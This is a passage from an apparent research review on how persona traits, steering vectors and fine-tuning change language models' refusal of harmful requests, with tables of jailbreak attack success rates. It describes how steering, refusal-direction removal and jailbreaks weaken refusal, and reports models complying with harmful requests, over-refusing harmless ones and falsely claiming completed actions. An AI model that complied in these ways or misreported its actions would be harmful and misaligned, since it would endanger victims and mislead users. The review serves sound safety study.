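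Steering may lead to harmful compliance by changing the first few words of an answer. A safety-trained model usually starts a refusal with an apology or "I can't", and then tends to continue refusing. If steering makes another opening more likely, the model tends to continue from that instead. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' word probabilities most at the start of an answer and much less afterwards. A steered persona could therefore comply because it speaks differently, without any change in how much it cares about the user or the victim.

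But steering doesn't always weaken refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors for various behaviours on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Combined with simple jailbreaks, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the changes were typically below 15 points.

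Vectors for sycophancy generally increased unsafe answers and pointed away from refusal, as the pleasing explanation predicts. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal and reduced unsafe answers, but it also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. A lower ASR under steering can therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement.

In the five larger models, the cosine with the refusal direction predicted the effect of steering very well, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured the effect as a slope:

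slope = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3

A slope does not capture any change that both directions share. If steering in each direction had raised the ASR by 40 points, the slope would be zero. The correlations therefore support the geometric account of how the two ends of a trait differ, but they do not show whether steering also does damage in both directions, as it did on Llama.

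To test the geometry more directly, they removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, then steered with what remained. This shrank the change in ASR by only about 15% to 25% on average in the models above 3B. If the removed part had caused the whole change, the ASR should have returned to its baseline.

Li and Kasneci obtained a similar result on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering raised the average ASR across several kinds of jailbreak from 1.5% to 12.5%, and removing the refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered it only to 10.8%. They then used an algorithm to search for a better direction to remove, one that would restore refusal of harmful requests while keeping the steered behaviour and not increasing refusal of harmless requests. This lowered the average ASR to 2.3%. The damage to refusal was therefore largely separable from the intended behaviour, at least for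 corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, the three behaviours they tested.

The same method could help decide between the explanations. If removing the damaging part of Llama's agreeableness vector restored normal refusal and left the model just as warm and cooperative, the 72.3% would be a side effect of the vector, and the pleasing explanation would lose its strongest result in this experiment. If restoring refusal always made the model less agreeable, the link between agreeableness and harmful compliance would be harder to dismiss.

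A simpler control would be to steer Llama with random vectors of the same length at the same layers. Li and colleagues report no such control for their personas. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) in which steering in random directions could break a model's safety. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that random steering changed refusal much less than equally strong steering that made the model represent the user as benign rather than adversarial. Steering along an unrelated belief, about the user's gender, changed refusal about as little as random steering did.

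The direction for seeing the user as benign was almost the same as the directions for seeing the user as trusting rather than sceptical and as conversational rather than hostile. These directions represent the model's beliefs about the user rather than its own traits. But a vector for agreeableness might also make a harmful request look more innocent, and the model would then comply because it misjudged the request, not out of deference to the user.

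Results for persona vectors also vary. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering against unwanted traits mostly improved safety in models of up to 14 billion parameters, except for sycophancy on Llama. Each result comes from a single run.

Li and colleagues' DeepSeek results count against the idea that steering always makes a model less safe. The neutral persona gave 28.8% unsafe answers, while the nine others averaged 21.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the high baseline to the steering strength of 4. But by their formula, a neutral persona adds no vector, so the strength should make no difference. If 28.8% is the model's usual rate in that setup, most of the steered personas refused more often than normal.

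General damage therefore plausibly explains most of the increase on Llama, where 23 of the 24 steered personas had an ASR of 29.5% or more, but this explanation does not apply to every model.

### What a steered persona has in common with a prompted one

A steered model can sound agreeable in everyday conversation and still differ internally from a model prompted to be agreeable. Li and colleagues compared Llama's activations for the agreeable persona across methods. The system prompt and the prompt with examples produced similar activations, with an average cosine of 0.92. The system prompt and steering produced less similar activations, with an average cosine of 0.52, which fell to 0.13 in the later layers. Some of these comparisons used a steering strength of 4, so the difference may be smaller at strength 1.

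*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) warns against assuming that a steering vector changes refusal by a route the model normally uses. The agreeable Llama's 72.3% under steering is therefore evidence about what happens when someone adds that vector. It is weaker evidence about how the model behaves when it plays an agreeable character, for which the prompted figure of 2.7% is more relevant. A developer who uses persona vectors still has to take the higher figure seriously, whatever its cause.

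### Larger models

Published work does not appear to extend the comparison beyond 32 billion parameters, and the trends below that size conflict. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested, refusal was more sensitive to the angle of the steering vector in larger models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, steering affected the larger Qwen3.5 model less, with an average attack success rate of 3.5%, compared with 9.4% for the smaller one. This may be because both models were steered at the same strength. If the larger model's activations were bigger, the vector would have changed them proportionally less.

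Under prompting, the larger Qwen3.5 model was no safer than the smaller one. It gave unsafe answers to 47.8% of requests with the disagreeable persona, compared with 40.5% for the smaller model. With the agreeable persona, the rate was about 10% for both. The gap between the personas did not shrink with size in this comparison, which covers only two models from one family.

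## What fine-tuning on agreeable or disagreeable dialogue does to refusal

Fine-tuning data can weaken or strengthen refusal even when nobody prompts or steers the model towards a character. Cheung and Yang report that training on low-agreeableness conversations protects refusal better than training on ordinary empathetic ones. The disagreeable speaker in these conversations is the user, who is blunt and sceptical while the assistant stays warm and calm, so the result doesn't show that a disagreeable assistant is safer.

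Both explanations are about the assistant's character, but training a model on conversations with difficult users doesn't necessarily make the model itself disagreeable. The experiments are more useful for checking whether a model can become warmer and still refuse harmful requests as often.

### A pilot with ten training sets

Cheung and Yang chose low agreeableness after a pilot on Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied the activations by 1.3, one layer at a time, and found that this weakened refusal the most at layer 10. Using that layer's activations as a stand-in for the model's safety-related features, they divided an existing corpus into ten subsets, one for each end of each Big Five trait. They then fine-tuned the model on each subset separately. The low-agreeableness subset gave the lowest attack success rate.

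Cheung and Yang don't give rates for the other nine subsets, so we can't tell how far low agreeableness was ahead of high agreeableness. The pilot also used a model and a set of harmful requests that reappear in the main experiments. They acknowledge this circularity and rely mainly on the three models they left out of the pilot.

The corpus comes from *PersonaFuse* (Tang, Yang and Abbasi, 2025), a method for training a model to adapt its personality to the situation. To create it, a language model read a user's message, selected the traits a good reply should show, and wrote the reply. For a user worried about losing a week's pay, it selected high agreeableness to provide comfort, high conscientiousness to explain things clearly, and high neuroticism, partly because the user was nervous.

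The labels that Tang and colleagues use therefore mostly describe the reply, whereas Cheung and Yang describe their subset as dialogues with low-agreeableness user turns. If Cheung and Yang selected dialogues by the original labels, some of the assistant's replies may have been disagreeable too. Their first main experiment used these dialogues without rewriting them, so the same uncertainty applies there.

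### Low-agreeableness data and empathetic data

In that experiment, Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four models on 1,431 examples from each of four datasets. EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv are existing collections of empathetic and emotional-support conversations. The Lahnala-style set follows work by Lahnala and colleagues (2022) on empathy and toxic language. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, on 300 harmful requests.

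| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
| ESConv | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 84.7 |
| Lahnala-style | 78.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| Low-agreeableness | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues made three of the four models much less safe, while the low-agreeableness data gave all four their lowest rate of harmful compliance. Compared with no fine-tuning, however, the low-agreeableness data reduced compliance by only 12 requests out of 300 on Qwen and 7 on SmolLM3, which could easily be chance. On those two models, it avoided the damage that the other datasets caused but did little to strengthen refusal. On Mistral, ESConv did almost as well, even though it wasn't selected for low agreeableness.

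Llama's large improvement is harder to interpret because the model refused so little before fine-tuning. A fall from 94% to 51% means that it learned to refuse, or at least to use refusal phrases. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a Llama-3.1-8B with a neutral persona gave unsafe answers only 3.3% of the time. The judges alone can't explain so large a difference. Cheung and Yang include "Instruct" in the names of the Qwen and Mistral models but not in Llama's, so they may have used the version of Llama without assistant training.

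The datasets differ in source as well as in the user's personality. People wrote EmpatheticDialogues, whereas a language model wrote the replies in the *PersonaFuse* corpus and may have passed on some of its caution. A fairer comparison would use the high-agreeableness subset of *PersonaFuse*. The pilot included that subset, but without its result we can't separate the effect of agreeableness from the effect of the source.

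A second test used 265 prompts, most of which included an attack, such as persuasion or a manipulated conversation history. The low-agreeableness data lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2 to 12 points compared with no training. On Llama, the Lahnala-style data did slightly better (86.4% compared with 88.3%).

The benefit varied by type of harm. Cheung and Yang attribute their breakdown for Llama to the second experiment, but its averages match the first, which used EmpatheticDialogues as the comparison. If the breakdown is from the first experiment, the low-agreeableness data reduced harmful answers from 93% to 30% on sexual content and from 83% to 27% on privacy violations, but only from 97% to 73% on hate speech and harassment. Greater concern for victims would not obviously explain this pattern, because harassment also has victims.

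### Rewriting one side of the conversation

The second experiment avoids the problem of different sources. Cheung and Yang took ordinary conversations between users and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o produce three versions:

- Warm replies: GPT-4o made the assistant warmer, following Ibrahim and colleagues' method, and left the user's messages alone.
- Blunt user: GPT-4o made the user sceptical, direct and resistant to social pressure, and left the assistant's replies alone.
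- Blunt user with warm replies: GPT-4o also rewrote the assistant to be warm and to calm the conversation down. This is the full method.

The versions contained between 3,069 and 3,231 examples. The table gives the attack success rate on the 300 harmful requests.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 60.7 | 38.0 | 95.7 |
| Warm replies | 49.0 | 36.0 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
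| Blunt user | 35.7 | 32.3 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| Blunt user with warm replies | 41.3 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 27.7 |

Training on warm replies weakened refusal in Qwen and SmolLM3 but strengthened it in Mistral and Llama. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as before the warmth training, but their training data included friendly refusals. Cheung and Yang describe their source conversations as free of harmful prompts and explicit refusals. Even so, warm training data didn't consistently produce the increase in compliance that the pleasing explanation would predict.

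The full method gave a lower rate than warm replies alone on all four models, but Qwen still ended 1 point above its untrained rate and SmolLM3 about 4 points above. On the 265 attack prompts, the full method did better than warm replies on three models but worse on Qwen, with a rate of 37.7% compared with 32.1% for warm replies. The paper's claim that the method improves both measures on all four models is therefore wrong for Qwen, whether the comparison is with warm replies or with the untrained model.

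Cheung and Yang tested whether the differences between the full method and warm replies could be due to chance. Because they compared four models on each measure, they required p < 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. On the 300 harmful requests, only Llama met the stricter threshold. Mistral (0.014) and SmolLM3 (0.022) came close, and Qwen (0.059) met neither threshold. On the attack prompts, Llama and SmolLM3 met the stricter threshold, while Mistral and Qwen met neither.

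### Why a blunt user might make the model safer

Changing only the user's messages gave the lowest attack success rate on every model except Mistral, but the models became less warm than under the full method. Cheung and Yang measured warmth with Ibrahim and colleagues' friend-or-stranger score.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
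| Warm replies | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.048 |
| Blunt user | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Blunt user with warm replies | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |

On Qwen and Mistral, the blunt-user data made the models colder than they were before training. SmolLM3 is an exception that the paper doesn't discuss. Its blunt-user version was as warm as the full-method version and gave fewer than half as many harmful answers (18.0% compared with 42.3%), so rewriting the assistant's turns made the model less safe without making it warmer.

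Cheung and Yang argue that the assistant is both warm and compliant in ordinary dialogue because no user tests its limits. A resistant user should break that association, and calm, friendly replies should then restore the warmth without the compliance.

This argument doesn't explain the blunt-user version well. GPT-4o kept the meaning of each request and the assistant's replies were unchanged, so the training data contained no additional examples of an assistant setting limits. The unedited ChatGPT replies alone may have made the model safer. Fine-tuning on the original conversations would test this, but the experiment has no such condition. It also has no version with an especially polite user, which would show whether the user's agreeableness matters.

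Cheung and Yang don't specify whether they trained the models to predict only the assistant's words, as is common in chat fine-tuning, or the user's words as well. If they included the user's words, the models were also trained to write as a blunt and sceptical speaker, which makes the difference between a disagreeable user and a disagreeable assistant less clear.

In the full method, the instructions for rewriting the assistant's replies told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid agreeing with unsafe framing. Cheung and Yang attribute the safety gains to conversational style alone, but these instructions could have added some safety guidance to the replies. The instructions can't explain the results for the blunt-user version, because GPT-4o didn't change the assistant's replies there.

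### Evasive answers and the keyword rule

Cheung and Yang's keyword rule can mislead, as the answers they print show. When asked about torture, the model trained with the full method apologised, said it wasn't sure what the user meant, and offered to help if they explained. It answered another harmful request by saying it wasn't an expert in the field. Both answers are harmless, but neither suggests that the model recognised a victim or had a principle against helping.

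In a five-turn conversation about a hacking tool, the same model withheld the harmful code at the end, but it also failed to answer most of the questions, including harmless ones, and kept repeating a general introduction instead. Cheung and Yang did not measure how often their models refused or evaded harmless requests, so some of the safety gain may come from the models becoming less responsive. General knowledge scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points under the full method.

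A small test of 50 multi-turn attacks on one model used a trained classifier instead of the keyword rule. The attacks succeeded 6% of the time after training on warm replies and 2% of the time with the full method, a difference of two conversations.

### Training on mental-health conversations

In their third experiment, Cheung and Yang applied the method to 1,000 mental-health support conversations and compared it with rewriting the same conversations for warmth alone. The table again shows the attack success rate on the 300 harmful requests.

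| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 95.3 |
| Warm replies | 74.0 | 61.0 | 25.0 | 60.7 |
| Blunt user with warm replies | 66.0 | 52.7 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The full method did better on all four models, and also on the attack prompts, where the improvement ranged from 7 points on Llama to 29 on SmolLM3. Five of the eight differences met the strict threshold. These results are the most consistent evidence for the method, although Qwen's rate of unsafe answers to the 300 requests was still 15 points higher than without training.

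Only the training data concerned mental health. The requests were the same general ones as before, so the experiment doesn't test how the models would treat someone in a crisis.

The results for the untrained models also show a measurement problem. Qwen's rate without training was about 40% in the first two experiments and 51% in this one. The requests were the same and the decoding was deterministic, so the model should have given the same answers each time. The 11-point shift is unexplained, and it is larger than several of the gains from the method.

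### Warmth and compliance as directions

To look for signs that warmth and compliance had separated inside the models, Cheung and Yang measured the cosine between the compliance direction and a similar direction for warmth. If the two directions overlap, training a model to be warmer should also make it more compliant. The table gives the average absolute value of the cosine.

| Model | No training | Warm replies | Blunt user with warm replies |
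|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

On Llama, the directions overlapped strongly before training and hardly at all afterwards, but ordinary warm training alone produced almost all of this reduction in overlap. The cosines correspond to angles of 88.3 degrees after warm training and 88.5 degrees after the full method. This 0.2-degree difference can't plausibly explain why one model answered 56% of the harmful requests in the second experiment and the other answered 28%.

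The explanation fits the other models no better. Warm training lowered SmolLM3's cosine by more than half, yet its attack success rate rose from 38% to 52%. On Qwen, the full method left a larger cosine than warm training did. All the values after training are also about as small as expected for unrelated directions; Zhong and Li's comparisons with random directions reached up to 0.045 in their models. The measure also ignores the cosine's sign, so a small value could mean that warmth points slightly towards compliance or slightly towards refusal.

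Cheung and Yang call this evidence exploratory. Their behavioural results suggest that a model can be warm and still refuse, but the cosines don't explain why one warm model refuses more than another.

### Training on personality statements alone

A more direct way to change the assistant's character is to train it on statements about itself. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer "I do not agree with this statement" to 66 short statements from a public collection of personality questionnaires. Each statement, such as "I insult people", described low agreeableness, low conscientiousness or low emotional stability, so the training pushed the assistant's description of itself towards being kind, dutiful and calm.

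Merzouk and colleagues combined this with latent adversarial training, which tries to make a behaviour hard to dislodge. For each statement x, the algorithm searches for a small change δ to the model's internal activations f(x) that makes it most likely to agree. It then updates the weights so that the model disagrees despite the change:

minimise over the weights: the largest loss(f(x) + δ) with |δ| ≤ ε

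Here the loss is high when the model fails to disagree, and ε limits the size of the change. On Qwen3-8B, 30 rounds of this training took minutes on one GPU and brought the attack success rate close to zero for direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. The training also worked on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker refusal, 8 rounds lowered the rate from 79% to 33% for direct requests and from 68–81% to 1–25% for the jailbreaks.

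One sentence in the training prompt might have taught refusal directly. It allowed the model to decline to answer a statement that conflicted with its values, and gave it a standard refusal to use. When Merzouk and colleagues trained the model again without this sentence, the attack success rate on direct requests was still only 4%, so the sentence doesn't explain most of the gain.

General unwillingness to answer explains only part of the effect. On 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 53% to 66%. Conventional latent adversarial training on thousands of harmful requests raised it to 99%.

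These results seem to contradict the pleasing explanation, since a model that denied being unkind or quarrelsome became much harder to persuade. But Merzouk and colleagues also trained a model on the opposite labels, so that it accepted the undesirable descriptions and rejected the desirable ones. That version could also reach a low attack success rate, as could versions trained on shuffled labels or on traits such as artistic interests. All of them lost much more general ability than the main version. At an attack success rate of 5% or less, the main version kept at least 19% more of its score on a short knowledge test than the others did.

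The particular traits therefore matter more for keeping the model capable than for reducing harmful answers. The reversed version isn't good evidence that a disagreeable assistant is safe, because a damaged model may give few harmful answers simply by giving few useful answers of any kind. The main version doesn't show that agreeableness makes an assistant safe either, because it changed three traits together and every training example taught the model to disagree under pressure. That habit could carry over to refusing requests, whatever the statements were about. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the refusal direction with the direction for this disagreement, which would help test this.

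### Making the assistant itself more or less agreeable

*Persona Cartography* (2026) provides the clearest test of a disagreeable assistant made by fine-tuning. It trained two LoRA adapters for each Big Five trait, one to strengthen the trait and one to weaken it. These adapters are added weights that a developer can switch on, scale or combine. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, scaling up each adapter moved its own trait fairly steadily.

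To make the adapters, the researchers had a teacher model write pairs of replies, one agreeable and one disagreeable. They trained the model to prefer whichever reply fit the intended persona, then trained it further on text in which it reflected on its own character. This made the assistant itself more agreeable or more disagreeable, whereas in Cheung and Yang's method the disagreeableness came from the user.

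Weakening agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B made it comply with more harmful requests. In a separate test that included jailbreaks, strengthening agreeableness reduced harmful compliance but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Both results favour the rule-rejecting explanation over the pleasing one. An assistant mainly trying to please the user would be unlikely to refuse more harmless requests.

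Combining the agreeableness adapter with one for conscientiousness gave a better balance. The model still resisted more jailbreaks than the original and refused only slightly more harmless requests. Conscientiousness alone had little effect on either measure. Agreeableness may have supplied the caution and conscientiousness may have helped the model apply it where needed, but the experiment doesn't test this.

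The researchers describe agreeableness as including trust and compliance as well as altruism and concern for others, so an adapter trained only on deference might have had the opposite effect. Moving the model along the agreeableness axis also changed how sycophantic it was, so the same trait can influence sycophancy and refusal separately.

*Persona Cartography* also includes a control adapter, trained to leave all five traits alone. It had almost as large an effect as the high-agreeableness adapter on how often Llama wrongly apologised to a user who disputed a correct answer. The training process therefore has effects of its own, so small differences from the original model are unreliable evidence of a trait's effect. These effects would not readily explain, though, why training for high and low agreeableness moved harmful compliance in opposite directions. The tests of harmful requests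 cover only one model, so they don't establish that the same happens in larger ones.

Other fine-tuning results are mixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that more "feeling" models were easier to jailbreak, whereas the unsafe mode in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* made a model score as less agreeable. The unsafe mode also raised extraversion and neuroticism in all five styles of training text, so unsafe training seems to do more to a model's character than make it less agreeable.

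## Whether the two explanations describe two different failures

A warm answer and a callous answer to the same harmful request may come from different processes, or from one process whose output varies in tone. Attack success rate counts both answers as successes, so it can't be used to tell these possibilities apart. If the processes differ, fixing one may not fix the other.

### What each explanation predicts

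A character that wants to please the user still treats the harm as a reason not to answer, but gives more weight to the user's wishes. If the character instead rejects rules, the harm is no reason to refuse, and a cruel character might even welcome it. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions.

| Question | If the model complies to please | If the model rejects rules |
|---|---|---|
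| How does the answer treat the harm? | It registers the harm and helps anyway | It endorses the harm or shrugs it off |
| Does the user's insistence matter? | Yes, compliance rises with it | Very little |
| What happens to harmless requests? | The model answers them as readily as before | The model may refuse some of them too |

The first row is less decisive than it looks, because a model could recognize the harm under either explanation. A character who breaks rules for fun also knows that the rules exist. A model that doesn't recognize the harm has made a mistake, perhaps because it accepted a false excuse or gave the request too little attention, and is neither pleasing anyone nor rejecting a rule.

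The other two rows separate the explanations better. If agreeable and disagreeable personas responded the same way to insistence and to harmless requests, there would be little reason to think they differed in more than tone.

### Endorsements and excuses in sample answers

Li and colleagues print several of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the plagiarism request. When they steered the model to be conscientious and agreeable, it called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and began a numbered list of advice. They interpret such answers as extra helpfulness, in which the model recasts a harmful request as a legitimate task.

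By the test in the table, though, an answer that endorses the harm fits rule rejection better, but this one came from one of the personas least likely to reject rules. Perhaps neither explanation applies. The answer uses a stock opening for an article on almost any subject, calling something a vital aspect of professional life, and then repeats the user's request nearly word for word. The steering may only have made the opening of a standard advice article more likely than the opening of a refusal, as Xiong and colleagues' work on first words would suggest.

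The careless persona behaved differently under prompting. It wondered why the user wanted to plagiarise, put the word "paraphrase" in inverted commas, and asked the user not to quote it. These details suggest that the request was improper. The persona complied casually and with some reluctance, which is closer to giving in than to contempt for the rule. When Li and colleagues steered the model to be careless instead, it refused and said that it wasn't supposed to be able to help. It therefore appealed to a rule, although the careless persona is meant to neglect rules.

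Li and colleagues also prompted a model to adopt a persona that combined the Dark Triad traits and asked it for hacking code. In the excerpt from its reply, the model offered to write the code and added a note about its limits, much as an ordinary assistant would, and nothing sounded hostile.

These are single examples, and the rest of each answer might change the impression, but they show that we can't infer the process from the persona's name. Disclaimers are not much more informative. On cybersecurity and misinformation, 65% to 70% of the unsafe answers that Li and colleagues classified gave a disclaimer and then complied. A disclaimer acknowledges the harm, but chat models often add one routinely.

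### Reasoning before the answer

Written reasoning might show how a model with a given persona gets from a harmful request to an answer. Li and colleagues collected 3,200 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with prompted personas. They used text patterns to count several kinds of sentences, including those in which the model recognises harm and those in which it justifies complying. The table gives the change in each count relative to the neutral persona.

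| Prompted persona | Justifying compliance | Recognising harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | −0.43 | +0.08 |
| Agreeable and conscientious | −0.38 | +0.11 |
| Careless | +0.94 | +0.03 |
| Dark Triad composite | +0.80 | −0.12 |
| Anxious and impulsive | +0.79 | −0.05 |
| Highly neurotic | +0.15 | −0.31 |

If a model wanted to please the user but still recognized the harm, we would expect it to resolve the conflict by looking for reasons why answering was acceptable. The agreeable persona did this less than the neutral one, which counts against the idea that prompted personas comply in order to please.

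The careless persona recognised harm about as often as the neutral persona but justified compliance more. Its higher rate of unsafe answers is therefore hard to attribute to overlooking the danger. Rule rejection also seems a poor explanation, because a character with no regard for rules has little need to justify complying.

However, the justification count includes any sentence that continues reasoning towards compliance. A persona that complies more often will produce more of those sentences, whatever its motive. The careless persona complied more often than the agreeable and conscientious one, so the count may partly measure how often each persona complied. Comparing only the traces that ended in unsafe answers would avoid this.

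The patterns are also crude, and one sentence can match several categories. Li and colleagues treat the counts as exploratory and did not have people check them. They tested the disagreeable persona on this model too, but left it out of the published comparison. The +0.94 is therefore a result for low conscientiousness, and the closest evidence on disagreeableness is the Dark Triad composite.

Across personas, recognition of harm appeared in 97% of reasoning traces on violence and 87% on cybersecurity, but only 57% on misinformation. Some harmful answers about misinformation may therefore occur because the model didn't recognize the harm, which neither explanation covers. However, the written reasoning may omit what influenced the answer, so a trace that doesn't mention harm doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize it.

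### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

Researchers can use a model's activations, rather than what it writes, to check whether it registers harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at activations at two points in the input to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The first is the last token of the user's request, and the second comes after the fixed markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's.

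At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. After the markers, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that a model answered therefore tended to look harmful at the first point and acceptable at the second. Removing the markers also weakened refusal. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%.

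To score a request, Zhao and colleagues compared its activation h at the first point with the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests:

harmfulness score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful examples. They calculated a refusal score the same way at the second point, using refused and accepted requests.

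A score like this might reflect alarming words rather than anything the model uses to judge harm. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked the model, alongside each request, whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The right answer for harmless requests was therefore "No", which is also a typical refusal word.

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, even though either can make a model refuse a harmless request without the added question. Their average cosine similarity in Llama-2 was only about 0.1.

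The refusal direction seems to reflect refusing more than recognising a harmful topic when researchers take the activations after the markers, as Arditi and colleagues did. A persona vector that points away from this direction could weaken refusal and leave recognition of harm intact.

The next table shows how often the harmfulness score was still positive for harmful requests that the models answered. The jailbreaks added a machine-generated string to the request, reworded it persuasively, or placed it inside a prepared prompt.

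| Harmful request that the model answered | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Added string | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Prepared prompt | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

Llama-2 detected the harm in almost all the plain requests it answered. Llama-3 and Qwen2 did so in only slightly more than half of theirs, so much of their compliance may have begun with misclassifying the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off at zero is somewhat arbitrary, and a different one would change these proportions.

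Persuasive rewording made the request register as harmless in more than half the cases on Llama-2, but less often on the other two models. The harmfulness score could therefore help show whether a model steered towards agreeableness complies because it mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one. If that score stayed high and only the refusal score fell, the model would more plausibly be complying despite recognising the harm.

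A high score wouldn't show why the model complied, though, because it could result from deference to the user, indifference to the victim or just damage to the model's ability to refuse. Zhao and colleagues did not test personas, and their three models are all older ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Differences between equally compliant models

Two models can give harmful answers at the same rate and differ in almost every other way. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared altered versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that had almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests. The models' answers scored close to 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

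The researchers asked each version whether a harmful request violated safety policy, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether it sought usable harmful advice. One version of each model gave nearly the same judgements as the original, even though it answered such requests when users made them. Another version no longer judged the requests harmful.

Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety before answering. The table shows the harmfulness scores.

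| Model | Judgement of harm | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Kept | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lost | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kept | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lost | 4.9 | 2.5 |

With reflection, the Qwen version that still recognised harm returned to safe answers, while the other hardly changed. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works much better when a model can still recognise harm. Their Llama results don't support this, because the version that still recognised harm improved by 2.3 points and the other by 2.4.

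The versions also differed in ability. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text, the original Llama scored 71.7%. The version that kept its judgement of harm scored 65.4%, and the version that lost it scored 49.5%. Some apparent indifference to harm may therefore be part of a wider loss of ability.

The versions that kept their judgement also claimed to have completed actions they had no means of performing, and they made up information about things that don't exist. Further training greatly reduced these false claims without restoring refusal, so accepting impossible tasks and accepting harmful ones are at least partly separate habits.

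A model that recognises harm, accepts nearly every request and changes its behaviour when reminded about safety somewhat resembles one that complies to please the user, but it might simply treat every request as something to fulfil, without any particular concern for the user. Nobody had given these models an agreeable persona. This version of Qwen also scored close to the original on Big Five questionnaires, so a model can lose refusal almost completely without its self-rated agreeableness changing much.

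The other version doesn't fit rule rejection any better. A rebellious character should be able to identify the rule it is breaking, but this model had stopped classifying harmful requests as violations. The study shows that harmful compliance can involve more than one kind of failure, but those failures don't correspond neatly to the agreeable and disagreeable explanations.

### The same vector under two personas

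In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing motives by measuring which tasks a model chose under different personas. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it completed. They used these choices to estimate a preference score for each task, then found a direction in the model's activations that predicted the scores. They derived this direction from the ordinary assistant, with no persona prompt.

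They then steered along this preference vector on harmful requests. At the same steering strength, the ordinary assistant complied 45% of the time and a persona prompted to be evil complied 95% of the time. Without steering, the evil persona never complied.

A judge model also rated how evil the answers sounded on open questions that gave the model nothing to refuse. Steering raised the evil persona's average from 3.14 to 4.9 but left the assistant's at 1.02, the bottom of the scale. Steering could therefore make the assistant help with harmful requests without making it sound evil on the open questions, but it made the evil persona both more compliant and more evil.

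Gilg and colleagues attribute the evil persona's compliance to the change in character. That can't be the whole cause, since the assistant's compliance reached 45% without it. If the vector weakens refusal by the same amount under both personas, the evil character accounts for at most the other 50 points. The evil persona is also much more extreme than a disagreeable one, because its prompt defines it as a character whose purpose is cruelty and who wants to help with threats, sabotage and manipulation.

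This persona's choices between tasks partly fit the prediction about harmless requests. Its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), and its least preferred tasks included naming types of renewable energy and explaining machine learning in simple words. But choosing another task isn't the same as refusing, and the prompt states that constructive tasks disgust the character.

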